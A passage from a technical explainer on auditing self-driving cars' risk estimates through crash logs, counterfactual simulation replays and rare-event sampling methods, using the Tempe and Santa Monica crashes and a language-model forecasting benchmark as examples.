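| Time stamps | To cut the log off at the moment of decision | Yes, to the second |
| Software version | To rerun the agent and avoid mixing versions | Yes |

The regulation's log covers events such as switching the system on or off, emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions. It shows when a car began an emergency manoeuvre, but not the car's estimate of how likely a collision was. Time stamps to the nearest second are also too coarse for an estimate that covers the next two seconds.

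Article 12 of the EU's AI Act is broader and less specific. Systems covered by the Act's high-risk rules must be able to record events automatically throughout their life, including events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system's operation. Companies must generally keep these logs for at least six months. The article lists what the logs must contain only for certain biometric systems, so a company with another kind of system could arguably comply without recording any probabilities. Cars are largely exempt because they have their own approval rules.

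Auditors also need a record of the agent's decisions not to act, because without those cases they have nothing to reweight. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, the researchers who ran a 2023 simulation study urge health systems to track which patients a model's predictions affected, because the altered outcomes can mislead other models too. In the United States, NHTSA's standing order on automated driving requires companies to report certain crashes, but a robotaxi that correctly predicts a child will run out and slows in time generates no such report.

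## Replaying a driving emergency in simulation

A simulator lets an auditor change what a car did without putting anyone at risk. A counterfactual replay of a single emergency takes five steps:

1. Reconstruct the scene from the sensor logs: the road, the car's own motion, and the position and speed of everyone its cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) detected.
2. Choose a branch point. The simulation follows the record up to that moment and may depart from it afterwards.
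3. Substitute a different action, another version of the software, or a reference driver model, which predicts how a specified human driver would respond.
4. Run the scene forward. In a log replay, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. In a reactive simulation, they respond to it.
5. Compare the result with the record: whether there is contact and, if so, how fast and at what angle.

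Before substituting anything, the auditor should rerun the original software. If it doesn't reproduce the recorded crash, the reconstruction may be missing something, or the mismatch may be random variation between runs. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator, built from real driving logs, in which repeating an identical run changed whether a collision happened in at least 5% of episodes.

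A replay can test only what the agent does after the branch point, because everything before that point, including the car's speed, is fixed. If the replay branches when a danger comes into view, it can test only how the agent reacted.

### Takeovers and fatal crashes

Waymo used replays early on to study crashes that a human operator may have prevented. In 2019 its cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with trained operators who could take over. When an operator took over to avoid a crash, nobody could observe whether the car would have avoided it alone. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company simulated what would have happened if the operator had not taken over.

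Waymo started each simulation at the moment the operator took over. It gave the simulator the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration, along with the recorded sensor data, and let the software keep driving. It then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded position of another road user. An overlap didn't prove there would have been a crash. Suppose the software would have slowed for a pedestrian on the sidewalk, but the operator took over and kept going. The driver behind had no reason to slow in the recording, so in the simulation that car drives into the back of Waymo's. In such cases, Waymo replaced the recorded movement with a model of how a person would brake or swerve.

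More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The other simulations produced 29 contacts, in addition to 18 real ones, and Waymo expected none of the 47 to cause severe injuries. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations "informative, but not definitive". Their models gave one fixed response to each situation, but people's response times vary enough to determine whether a crash happens. They also modelled reactions only where the first pass had found an overlap, so they could rule out false collisions but would miss a collision caused by somebody reacting badly to the car's different movement.

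In 2021, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, none of which involved a Waymo car, and simulated them with the company's software in place of one of the drivers. In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and it avoided every crash. In another 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond, and it avoided 82% of the crashes and reduced the severity of another 10%. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit the simulated Waymo car from behind and the outcome didn't change. The first set mostly tests how the software drives before anything goes wrong, such as whether it stops at a red light, while the second tests how it reacts once another driver has started a conflict.

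### Rerunning the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash is unusually useful because it lists how the software classified her at each moment. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it ignored her earlier movement when predicting her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected that she was in the car's path, but a built-in one-second delay, intended to prevent needless braking, stopped it from acting. The operator was looking away from the road until just before the impact.

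The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. In effect, it treated the probability of such a crossing as close to zero. A replay that began 1.2 seconds before impact would have revealed the harmful delay but not this error.

Uber later ran a newer version of its software on the same sensor data. The company told the NTSB that this version recognised a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and started to brake more than 4 seconds before impact. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, simulated its own emergency braking system, which Uber had disabled during automated driving. Because Herzberg might have moved differently if the car had braked, Volvo tried 20 variations of her path. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

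Uber's result is weak evidence that the newer software was safe in general, since the engineers who revised it knew about this crash. To avoid this problem, Schwall and colleagues simulated takeovers with the software the cars were running at the time, because newer versions had benefited from the lessons of those takeovers. The rerun is better evidence about what information the original software had. If a later version could recognise Herzberg from the same data 4.5 seconds before impact, an auditor can count the information needed to recognise her as available to the car at that point.

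### The attentive driver behind the 14 mph figure

Waymo defended its taxi in Santa Monica by comparing the actual impact speed, under 6 mph, with the 14 mph that a reference driver model gave for "a fully attentive human driver in this same situation". The company calls its model peer-reviewed but doesn't name it. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* links those words to a September 2022 Waymo post about benchmarking, so the model is presumably NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which the company was using that year.

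*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how Waymo uses NIEON, a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the danger when another road user does something surprising. One part of the model determines when the driver responds and another determines the manoeuvre. The simulation tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps whichever turns out best, whereas a real driver would have to choose without knowing the results.

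The timing is harder to model, because it's often unclear when a driver's response time should start. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) measures it from when the driver first receives surprising evidence of an event that requires a response, and models that evidence as accumulating until the driver acts. Surprise depends on what the driver expected, so even a model of reactions contains some assumption about risk. A driver who expects children to run out might respond sooner than one who doesn't.

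NIEON is a demanding standard for Waymo's taxi in one respect, because it models a driver who always watches the road, and no real driver does. When Waymo placed it in the responding role in reconstructed fatal crashes, it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. But the company designed the test to compare averages over groups of similar scenarios. Kusano and colleagues say that beating the model in every variation isn't practical, and that applying it to some scenarios requires expert judgement. A figure for one crash depends more heavily on those judgements than an average does.

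Some simple physics shows how much depends on timing. A car that brakes with constant deceleration a over a distance d slows from v₀ to v according to

v² = v₀² − 2ad.

If the taxi and the modelled driver both braked hard, at 0.8 g, slowing from 17 to 6 mph would take 3.2 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 mph would take 1.2 metres. A car at 17 mph covers the 2-metre difference in about 0.27 seconds, so braking about a quarter of a second earlier would account for the whole difference between 14 and 6 mph.

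Waymo estimated that the modelled driver would have hit the girl at 14 mph, but the speed would have been about 12 mph if the driver had braked 0.1 seconds sooner and about 16 mph if it had braked 0.1 seconds later. Models of human drivers still make errors in timing. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) presents a newer model that, when another vehicle intrudes from the side, slightly overestimates how long people take to steer and underestimates how long they take to brake. Changing the model's threshold for surprise can't correct both errors, because that shifts every response time in the same direction. Waymo should therefore have given a range with its estimate.

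### What speed the street called for

Waymo hasn't published its modelled driver's starting speed. Its phrase "in this same situation" suggests that the modelled driver took over at 17 mph, as the girl came into view. Such a replay can't test the earlier risk estimate that made 17 mph seem safe, because it gives the human driver the same speed.

The table shows what happens when the starting speed changes. In each case, the human driver's brakes are assumed to take effect one second after the girl becomes visible, and the taxi's 0.27 seconds sooner. Both vehicles brake at 0.8 g, and the girl appears about 9 metres before the point of contact. These assumptions reproduce Waymo's two figures at 17 mph, but the company has not published the true values.

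| Starting speed | Impact speed with the taxi's reaction | Impact speed with the human driver's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (the posted limit) | 24 mph | 25 mph |
| 20 mph | 15 mph | 20 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 8 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

Starting 2 mph slower helps the human driver almost as much as reacting as fast as the taxi. A human driver who had slowed to 12 mph would have stopped in time, even though the taxi, which reacted faster, did not stop in time from 17 mph. The taxi would have stopped in time from 15 mph, whatever the assumed delay or braking force, because its braking took at least 17² − 6² = 253 off the square of its speed, and 15² is 225.

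To audit the estimate, the auditor has to branch the replay before the girl appeared. According to the NTSB, the taxi had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school, then turned left onto the street where the crash happened. The turn is a reasonable branch point. By then the software could have determined that the taxi was beside a school at about 8:30 on a weekday morning, and the stopped cars would soon be in view. The auditor would give reviewers only this information, ask them for the probability that somebody would step out, and then ask what speed that probability justified.

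If the five stopped cars took up about 35 metres, passing them at 12 mph instead of 17 would have added only about two seconds. The taxi was empty, so the delay would have mattered only to Waymo and the traffic behind it. Delaying an empty car by two seconds is surely much less than a thousandth as bad as hitting a child, so the action threshold here would be lower than the 0.001 in the earlier robotaxi example. However, an auditor who uses a much lower threshold has to apply it consistently, and it might also require cars to crawl past parked vehicles on streets where almost nobody steps out.

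The speed of 17 mph also isn't enough to tell how cautiously the software was planning to drive. The taxi could have left the 15-mph zone at the limit, 40 feet earlier, and been accelerating gently towards 25 mph. It could also have been holding 17 mph because of the children, or have been speeding inside the zone. The planned speed for the next few seconds would help distinguish these possibilities, and it should be in Waymo's logs.

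If a replay starts earlier, small changes in timing can decide whether there is a crash. The girl came from the taxi's left, and the impact was near its front-right headlight, so she had almost crossed in front of it. If the taxi had kept to 15 mph for the 40 feet after the zone ended, it would have arrived about 0.2 seconds later, even without braking. A child running at 3 metres per second covers 0.6 metres in that time, which might have been enough to clear the car. But a taxi driving much faster might have passed before she stepped out, so reckless driving can look safe if the simulated girl always appears at the recorded instant. The table avoids this by fixing her distance from the car. A fuller audit would run the simulation many times, varying whether and when somebody steps out, to estimate the probability of a crash.

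### The company's case and its critics'

The table supports arguments on both sides. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed. Under the assumptions above, a taxi at the posted limit would have hit the girl at about 24 mph. Leonora Camner of Santa Monica Families for Safe Streets also sees speeding and distracted drivers as the main danger to children. She argues in Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* that more Waymo cars, together with better street design, would make the city's streets safer.

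The girl's movements also count in the company's favour. Police said that she entered the road outside an available crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to SMDP's *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. That could have made her appearance more surprising, although children leaving cars at drop-off time often don't walk to the crosswalk. Waymo also told the US Senate in February 2026 that its cars had a twelfth as many injury-causing crashes with pedestrians as human drivers. That record is relevant to whether the cars should be on the road, but they could have it and still make bad estimates outside schools at drop-off time, because only a small share of driving takes place there.

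Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless car safety, makes the main argument against Waymo in Axios' *Robot vs. human*. He says a careful, competent human driver would have adapted to the chaos of school drop-off and avoided the need for a panic stop, or would have taken another route. He notes that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, wants Waymo to release its video, which might show what the girl was doing before she emerged. The Robot Report notes that the 14 mph figure is hard to verify without the video. The Teamsters union has asked California to suspend Waymo's permit, but it also objects to robotaxis because they threaten drivers' jobs.

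The dispute is partly about which kind of human driver the taxi should have to match. NIEON models an attentive driver, while Koopman has in mind a driver who is also careful. A draft international standard that Kusano and colleagues quote uses the phrase "competent and careful human driver", which is closer to Koopman's position. Waymo has good evidence that its taxi reacted faster than an attentive driver would have, but it has published nothing comparable to show that a careful driver would have been driving at 17 mph. Koopman's claim also needs evidence, since he knew about the crash when he judged the speed. That evidence could come from reviewers who judge the speed without knowing about the crash, or from measurements of how fast careful drivers pass that school.

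Neither federal agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026. The NTSB's account of 3 March is still preliminary and gives neither an impact speed nor a probable cause. The official accounts even disagree about the scene. The NTSB describes a Suburban stopped in a queue at a stop sign, while NHTSA wrote of a double-parked SUV when it opened its investigation. A reconstruction would have to settle this, because the two scenes might suggest different chances of a child getting out. (NHTSA's recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, which Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported in November, is a separate matter.)

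NHTSA has asked Waymo for much of what an audit of the estimate would need. The agency's questions, which appear in Waymo's reply, include a request for video from 30 seconds before contact, synchronised with the taxi's speed, its planned paths and the movements it predicted for other road users. NHTSA also asked for any simulations of the incident, and asked how the taxis recognise school zones and groups of children and how often each taxi had driven through a school zone. That last number could be the denominator for a rate. But predicted movements may not reveal the software's estimate of a hidden danger, since the software predicts no path for a child the sensors haven't detected. The auditor would also need to know whether the software assigned any probability to somebody emerging from behind the cars.

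### When other road users cannot react

Log replay is the simplest way to run a scene forward, and it can make a cautious car look dangerous. If the simulated taxi slows beside the queue, a recorded car behind it will keep going and hit it. To measure how often this happens, Li and colleagues ran four driving programs through 656 pairs of episodes, with log replay in one episode of each pair and reactive traffic in the other. They counted a collision as the tested car's fault unless that car was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind.

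| | Log replay | Reactive traffic | Change per pair of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a collision that was not the tested car's fault | 195 | 9 | −0.28 |
| Episodes with a collision that was the tested car's fault | 113 | 139 | +0.04 |

Under log replay, nearly all of the collisions that were not the tested car's fault were rear-end crashes, and only 6% followed hard braking by the tested car. Departing from the recorded speed was usually enough to cause one. According to the study's summary, log replay also undercounts collisions the tested car causes, but the evidence is weak because the 95% confidence interval for the change, −0.02 to 0.10, includes zero.

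Reactive traffic adds its own assumptions. Li and colleagues say nobody has tested whether their simulated traffic behaves like real traffic. When they replaced it with a few vehicles that used a standard formula to keep their distance, the outcome changed in about half of the episodes, partly because there were fewer vehicles.

Pedestrians are harder still. In AETHER, a pedestrian near the curb steps out during a short interval Δt with probability

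1 − exp(−λΔt).

The rate λ depends on factors including the gap to the nearest approaching vehicle, whether that vehicle is yielding, and how long the pedestrian has waited. In 92% of tests, pedestrians stepped out earlier when the car yielded. But drivers rarely yielded in the data, so the researchers assumed a size for the effect of yielding, and the 92% partly reflects that assumption. A model fitted to recorded pedestrians in general may also poorly predict how a nine-year-old running to school behaves.

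A simulator can also give the tested software misleading images, because once the car leaves its recorded path, the simulator has to generate views that no camera recorded. AETHER treats these views as reliable only while the car stays within two or three metres of the path, depending on the driving program, and within 10 degrees of the recorded heading. With reactive traffic, 64% of the collisions that were the tested car's fault happened within those limits. Poor images may have contributed to some of the others. The problem is smaller when replaying a slower taxi, which would stay in its lane, than when replaying a swerve.

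### Asking a world model what would have happened

Driving world models can generate the whole scene. These neural networks take a short video of a drive and a planned path for the car, and produce video of what might come next. Developers have said that several of them can answer counterfactual questions, and Waymo has shown its own model replaying a recorded drive along a different route. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that the usual way of using these models answers a different question.

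Let H be the recording up to the branch point, F⁺ the recording after it, and a′ the alternative action. A world model normally produces a video Y from

p(Y | H, a′).

The question about a recorded episode requires

p(Y | H, F⁺),

where Y is now the video that would have followed from a′ in that same episode. The difference is F⁺, which shows what actually happened. If a car emerged from a side street only after the branch point, nothing in H need indicate that it was there. The model can then produce a realistic video of an empty junction.

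On a real road, no one can observe what would have happened after a different action, so Zhang and colleagues tested the argument in CARLA, a driving simulator that can run the same situation more than once. They built 186 cases in which another vehicle emerged from a side street, cut in or braked. For each case they recorded the original drive, a drive with the alternative action and the same event, and a drive with the alternative action but without the event. Two world models, Vista and DrivingWorld, received 1.5 seconds of video and predicted the next second. A score of 0 meant the prediction resembled the drive without the event, and a score of 1 meant it matched the drive with the event.

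Vista scored 0.38 and DrivingWorld 0.31 on one of the study's two measures of image similarity, so both were closer to leaving the event out than to showing it. The researchers then supplied the missing evidence from the later recording. They estimated each object's distance, shifted its image to match the camera's position on the alternative drive, and had the world model fill the gaps. The scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. Almost all of the improvement came from the shifted images, which scored 0.68 and 0.67 before the final stages of filling and blending, and the world models mainly made the result look better.

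The test covers only one second, during which the other vehicles follow a script. Zhang and colleagues justify this by noting that people take about a second to respond. An auditor who wanted to branch at the taxi's left turn would need a longer simulation in which people react.

If a world model received the Santa Monica video up to the moment before the girl appeared, along with an instruction to drive at 12 mph, it might well show an empty lane. That would be wrong if the question were whether this girl would have been hit. But auditing the taxi's estimate requires knowing how likely anyone was to step out, given only what the taxi could detect beforehand, so the girl has to be left out of the input. A prediction from H alone is therefore the right kind to use, provided that children run out in the model's videos about as often as they do on real streets.

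## Estimating the true probability from many simulated continuations

A single simulated continuation can show a pedestrian stepping out or staying put, but it can't show how often each happens. To estimate that, an auditor freezes the simulation at the moment of decision and runs it forward many times. Each run gets a different random seed, a number that fixes all of the simulation's chance events, such as whether a door opens. The share of runs in which the event happens is an estimate of its probability. For crashes, *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) writes the estimate as

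(1/n) Σ I(Xᵢ),

where n is the number of runs, Xᵢ is what happens in run i, and I(Xᵢ) is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

The auditor can use the result as the reference probability, their best estimate of the true probability, and compare it with the agent's estimate. If somebody steps out in 100 of 50,000 continuations, the reference probability is 0.002, four times the robotaxi's estimate of 0.0005.

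### What to freeze

As with a world model, the frozen state should hold only what the agent could have known. If it included the Santa Monica girl already getting out of the car, she would step out in nearly every continuation, and the reference probability would be close to 1. Instead, the auditor keeps whatever the taxi's sensors, maps and clock supplied and draws everything else at random for each run. Suppose that 1% of queues like this one contain a child who is about to get out, that 20% of those children step into the lane within two seconds, and that nobody else ever does. Each run then starts with a 1% chance of including such a child, and the reference probability is

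0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.002.

The random draws have to be consistent with everything the agent detected. For example, if the sensors had detected a door opening, far more than 1% of the runs should include a child.

### A forecasting test built on replays

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) used replays to test the forecasts of 24 language models. The researchers froze each simulated world, drawn from three simulators, at a chosen point and replayed it from there 1,000 times. The models read a text report on the world up to that point and forecast what would happen next.

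| Simulator | What it simulates | Frozen at | Main use in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropolis, the open-source SimCity | 15 cities without a mayor | Game years 20 and 30 | Rare events |
| FreeCiv, a strategy game | Eight games between five computer-run civilisations | Turn 60 | Updating a forecast after one new fact |
| Starsim, a disease model | Four epidemics among 5,000 people each | Day 20 | Forecasting the effect of a vaccination |

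Even in a simulator, freezing the state requires care. Micropolis reseeded its random number generator from the computer's clock whenever it loaded a city, so runs were not reproducible until the researchers fixed this. For Starsim, they first pooled runs whose case counts on day 20 were within 15% of the reported count, but later replaced these with continuations of the exact epidemic that the report described.

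In the city simulator, Lee and colleagues asked 25 yes/no questions about each frozen city at each of four horizons, from 3 to 10 game years ahead, for a total of 3,000. Here q is the share of replays in which an event happened, and f is a model's forecast. They counted the 940 questions with q above 0 but no higher than 0.05 as rare. They scored these with the excess log score in bits, written KL(q‖f). For an event with a true probability of 0.015, the excess is 0.025 bits for a forecast of 0.05 and 0.42 bits for a forecast of 0.30. Luck in one run doesn't affect the score, because it uses q instead of a single outcome.

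All 24 models overestimated the probability of the rare events. Their average forecasts ranged from 0.05 to 0.30, while the true average was 0.015. None scored better than a constant forecast of 0.05, which had an excess of 0.035 bits, compared with 0.048 for the best model, GPT-5.5. More capable models tended to overestimate less, with a correlation of −0.68 between a model's average forecast and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. If the same bias affects questions about driving, a panel of language models could estimate the danger beside a stopped queue at several times its real value, making a sound estimate of 0.0005 seem dangerously low.

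Replays can also test forecasts of what an action will do, which real records rarely allow. In Starsim, the researchers continued the same frozen epidemics with and without a vaccination campaign. All 23 models that answered every question forecast the vaccinated outcomes better than a baseline that ignored the campaign. In FreeCiv, the researchers gave the models one new fact and asked them to revise their forecasts. When the fact mattered, the models usually revised in the right direction but often by the wrong amount. Across all cases, the forecasts moved by an average of 0.17, while the probabilities in the replays moved by 0.07.

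### How much of the overestimation is real

Selecting questions by their true probability can make even a well-calibrated forecaster seem to overestimate. Suppose that 90 events each have a 1% chance, 10 have a 41% chance, and nothing in the report distinguishes them. The best forecast for every event is the average, 5%. On the 90 rare events alone, that forecast is five times too high. The constant forecast of 0.05 also had an unfair advantage, because whoever chose it knew that no event in the set was more likely than that. (Lee and colleagues' selection does avoid the forecaster's dilemma, since it doesn't depend on the outcome of any one run.)

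A fairer comparison is with the base rate, the average frequency of the same event in the other simulated cities. Sixteen of the 24 models beat the base rate. In FreeCiv, rare events had a true average probability of 0.02, but the base rate averaged 0.17 and the models' forecasts averaged 0.21. Much of the apparent bias in that game could therefore come from failing to tell rare events from common ones. The same models gave events of middling probability an average of 0.31 when the true average was 0.50, so they weren't overestimating every danger.

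The bias changed with how the researchers asked, which selection can't explain. In a smaller test with eight models and five cities, the average overestimate on rare questions was 0.151 when each prompt contained one question and 0.072 when it contained 50. Some models may have been copying from the instructions. GPT-5 Mini answered about a quarter of the single-question prompts with exactly 0.65, a number from the sample answer. An auditor who asks a model about one emergency at a time uses the format that produced the larger bias.

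The researchers also requested the lowest reasoning setting that each model offered. They tried higher settings only on FreeCiv questions of moderate probability, where five of seven models improved, so they don't know whether more reasoning would correct the forecasts of rare events. The models were also at a disadvantage because they saw only a summary of each world, while the replays continued from its complete saved state. But at least in Starsim, the summary contained enough information for better forecasts than most models made, because a standard epidemic formula that used only numbers from the summary beat 17 of the 24 models.

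Lee and colleagues found that models' forecasts were too low in both simulated and real data, though these were forecasts of quantities, not rare yes/no events. When a model gives a 75th percentile, the outcome should exceed it at most 25% of the time. In FreeCiv, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded it 56% of the time. In forecasts of US measles cases from seasons between 1928 and 1962, outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded it 82% of the time, and all 28 models tested made the error. The measles test used only sizeable outbreaks and began each forecast before the peak, which makes high outcomes more likely than a forecaster would expect. Finding the same error in both settings is some evidence that simulated worlds can expose real weaknesses. However, because the forecasts were too low, they don't confirm that models overestimate rare dangers outside a simulator.

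An auditor could use the same method to produce seed questions for a panel of human or AI forecasters. Replaying a question gives an estimated probability as well as an outcome, so the auditor can see directly whether the panel says 0.05 when the estimate from the replays is 0.002.

### How many runs the auditor needs

If an event has probability p, the relative standard error of an estimate from n independent runs is

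√((1 − p)/(np)).

| True probability | Events expected in 1,000 runs | Relative standard error with 1,000 runs | Runs needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 14% | 1,900 |
| 0.002 | 2 | 71% | 49,900 |
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 141% | 199,900 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 3,162% | 100 million |

A thousand runs are enough to estimate the probability of an event with a 5% chance, but not of the dangers in an emergency audit. In 826 of the city simulator's questions, the event never happened in any replay. Lee and colleagues point out that the probability could still be as high as 0.003, at 95% confidence. Both the robotaxi's estimate and the auditor's fall within that range. Lee and colleagues left these questions out of the rare set.

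An auditor who only has to tell 0.0005 from 0.002 needs about 5,000 runs, by the same calculation as for real passes. Whether that is practical depends on the simulator. One Micropolis replay takes about a tenth of a second, but driving software is much slower. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, needed 26 hours for 2,000 runs with the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck, or 47 seconds per run. At that speed, 50,000 runs would take 27 days on one machine and cost about $790 at their quoted computing price. Many machines could share the work, and the price is affordable for an investigation of a serious crash. But 100 million runs for a one-in-a-million danger would cost about $1.6 million. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes more efficient sampling as essential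 when the simulation runs the actual driving software.

### Importance sampling and multilevel splitting

Importance sampling makes the dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. If g(x) is the probability of drawing conditions x in the altered simulation and p(x) is their realistic probability, each run gets the weight p(x)/g(x), and the estimate is

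(1/n) Σ I(Xᵢ) · p(Xᵢ)/g(Xᵢ).

In the queue example, 1,000 ordinary runs would include about 10 with a child about to get out, and the child would step into the lane in about two of them. If the auditor instead puts such a child in half of the runs, about 500 runs include one, and the child steps into the lane in about 100 of them. Each of those 100 runs has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 100 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.002. The estimate is the same as before, but its relative standard error is 9.5% instead of 71%. Getting an error that small would take about 55,000 ordinary runs.

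The method works badly if the event can also happen in a way the auditor didn't make more common. Suppose an adult also steps out in one of every 2,000 queues without a child, so that the true probability is about 0.0025. The 500 runs without a child have only a 22% chance of including such an adult, so the estimate usually leaves adults out. When one does appear, that one run has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and roughly doubles the estimate.

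Engineers use importance sampling to test aircraft collision-avoidance systems. As *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes, they simulate mostly dangerous encounters and reweight the results to get an unbiased probability of a near collision. For cars, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) starts with simulated traffic that imitates ordinary driving and amplifies its rare dangerous events, so that estimating a crash rate takes far fewer runs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, apply the idea to rare events in a language model's outputs, some with a probability of one in a billion.

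Multilevel splitting and the closely related subset simulation approach a rare event in stages. If a collision C can happen only after a near approach B, and B only after a more distant approach A, then

P(C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | B).

Suppose a pedestrian comes within three metres of the car in 10% of runs, comes within one metre in 10% of those, and makes contact in 20% of those. The probability of contact is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002. To estimate it by splitting, the auditor runs 1,000 continuations, saves the simulation's state whenever a pedestrian comes within three metres, and starts 1,000 new runs from those saved states with fresh random seeds. The auditor then starts a third set of 1,000 runs from states saved at one metre. If the restarted runs were independent, the relative standard error would be about 15%, compared with 41% for 3,000 ordinary runs. The real error is somewhat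 larger because runs restarted from the same state share a history. *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* (2025), a study of power-grid failures, recommends stages with a probability of about 0.1 and at least 1,000 samples for each.

Splitting needs a measurable sign that a run is getting closer to the event. Distance works for a pedestrian who walks slowly towards the road, but a child who runs out from behind a car may be hit without first passing through any useful intermediate distance. The auditor could define the stages differently, for example as a child in the car, the door opening and the child entering the lane. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test driving software, said they already use similar methods but struggle when a scenario has many variables.

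### Searches that find failures without estimating their probability

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures directly. Warner and colleagues simulated a car cutting in front of a truck and added errors to the truck's perception of the car's position. A reinforcement-learning program chose the errors, and its rewards favoured collisions, especially those caused by more likely errors. They also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the errors that brought the vehicles closest together.

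| Method | Runs | Share ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

The 2,000 ordinary runs produced no collisions, so the probability of a collision under the assumed errors is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, and neither 94.6% nor 3.1% is that probability. Stress testing therefore produced collisions at least 600 times as often as they would occur by chance. To estimate the probability from such a search, the auditor would have to calculate how likely the search was to choose each sequence of errors, then weight the collisions as in importance sampling. The search would also have to cover every important kind of failure, but Warner and colleagues found that stress testing tends to repeat one pattern. Even a correctly weighted result would not describe a particular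 truck, because the researchers based the errors on the worst sensor a specification would allow, not on measurements.

An auditor can still learn from the failures themselves. Of the nine collisions that diffusion-based sampling found, four were unavoidable given the truck's brakes, and Warner and colleagues attributed the other five to the planner.

Other searches also find dangerous scenarios without estimating how likely they are. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, combined speeds, distances and decelerations from real rear-end crashes into 60,480 test scenarios for Baidu's driving software. The search found 84% of the dangerous ones, but that figure measures how thorough the search was and would be the same however often those scenarios occurred on the road. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises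 a public ranking, the CARLA Leaderboard, for adding up failures in ordinary and critical tests without relating the number of each kind of test to how often such situations occur on the road. An auditor needs something closer to a quantity that *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) defines, the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from the conditions in which the vehicle will operate.

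### When the simulator's assumptions decide the answer

More runs reduce the random error in a reference probability but can't correct a mistake in the simulator. The 0.002 came from assuming that 1% of queues contain a child about to get out and that 20% of those children step into the lane. A million runs would give a result very close to 0.002 without adding any evidence for either assumption. If only 0.25% of queues contained such a child, the result would be 0.0005, the same as the robotaxi's estimate.

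The most serious objection to simulated reference probabilities is that an auditor could fail or clear an agent by choosing the assumptions. The auditor should therefore calculate the probability under every plausible combination of assumptions and report the range.

| Queues with a child about to get out | 10% step into the lane | 20% step into the lane | 40% step into the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
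| 0.25% | 0.00025 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 2% | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

The highest figure is 32 times the lowest, and the action threshold of 0.001 falls between them, so the auditor can't tell from this evidence whether the robotaxi should have slowed. After importance sampling, the auditor can change the share of queues with a child by adjusting the weights, without new runs. For example, if the share falls from 1% to 0.25%, a weight of 0.02 becomes 0.005.

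*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis to find the parameters that matter most, so that engineers can collect data on them. Here, the auditor could watch stopped queues outside the school at drop-off time. If a child was about to get out in 30 of 2,000 queues, the share is 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0% to 2.1%. Even if the chance of the child stepping into the lane could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, the reference probability would now be between about 0.001 and 0.009. That range is wide, but all of it is at or above the threshold, so the auditor could conclude, without knowing the exact risk, that 0.0005 was too low and that slowing was justified.

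### Checking the simulator against real crashes

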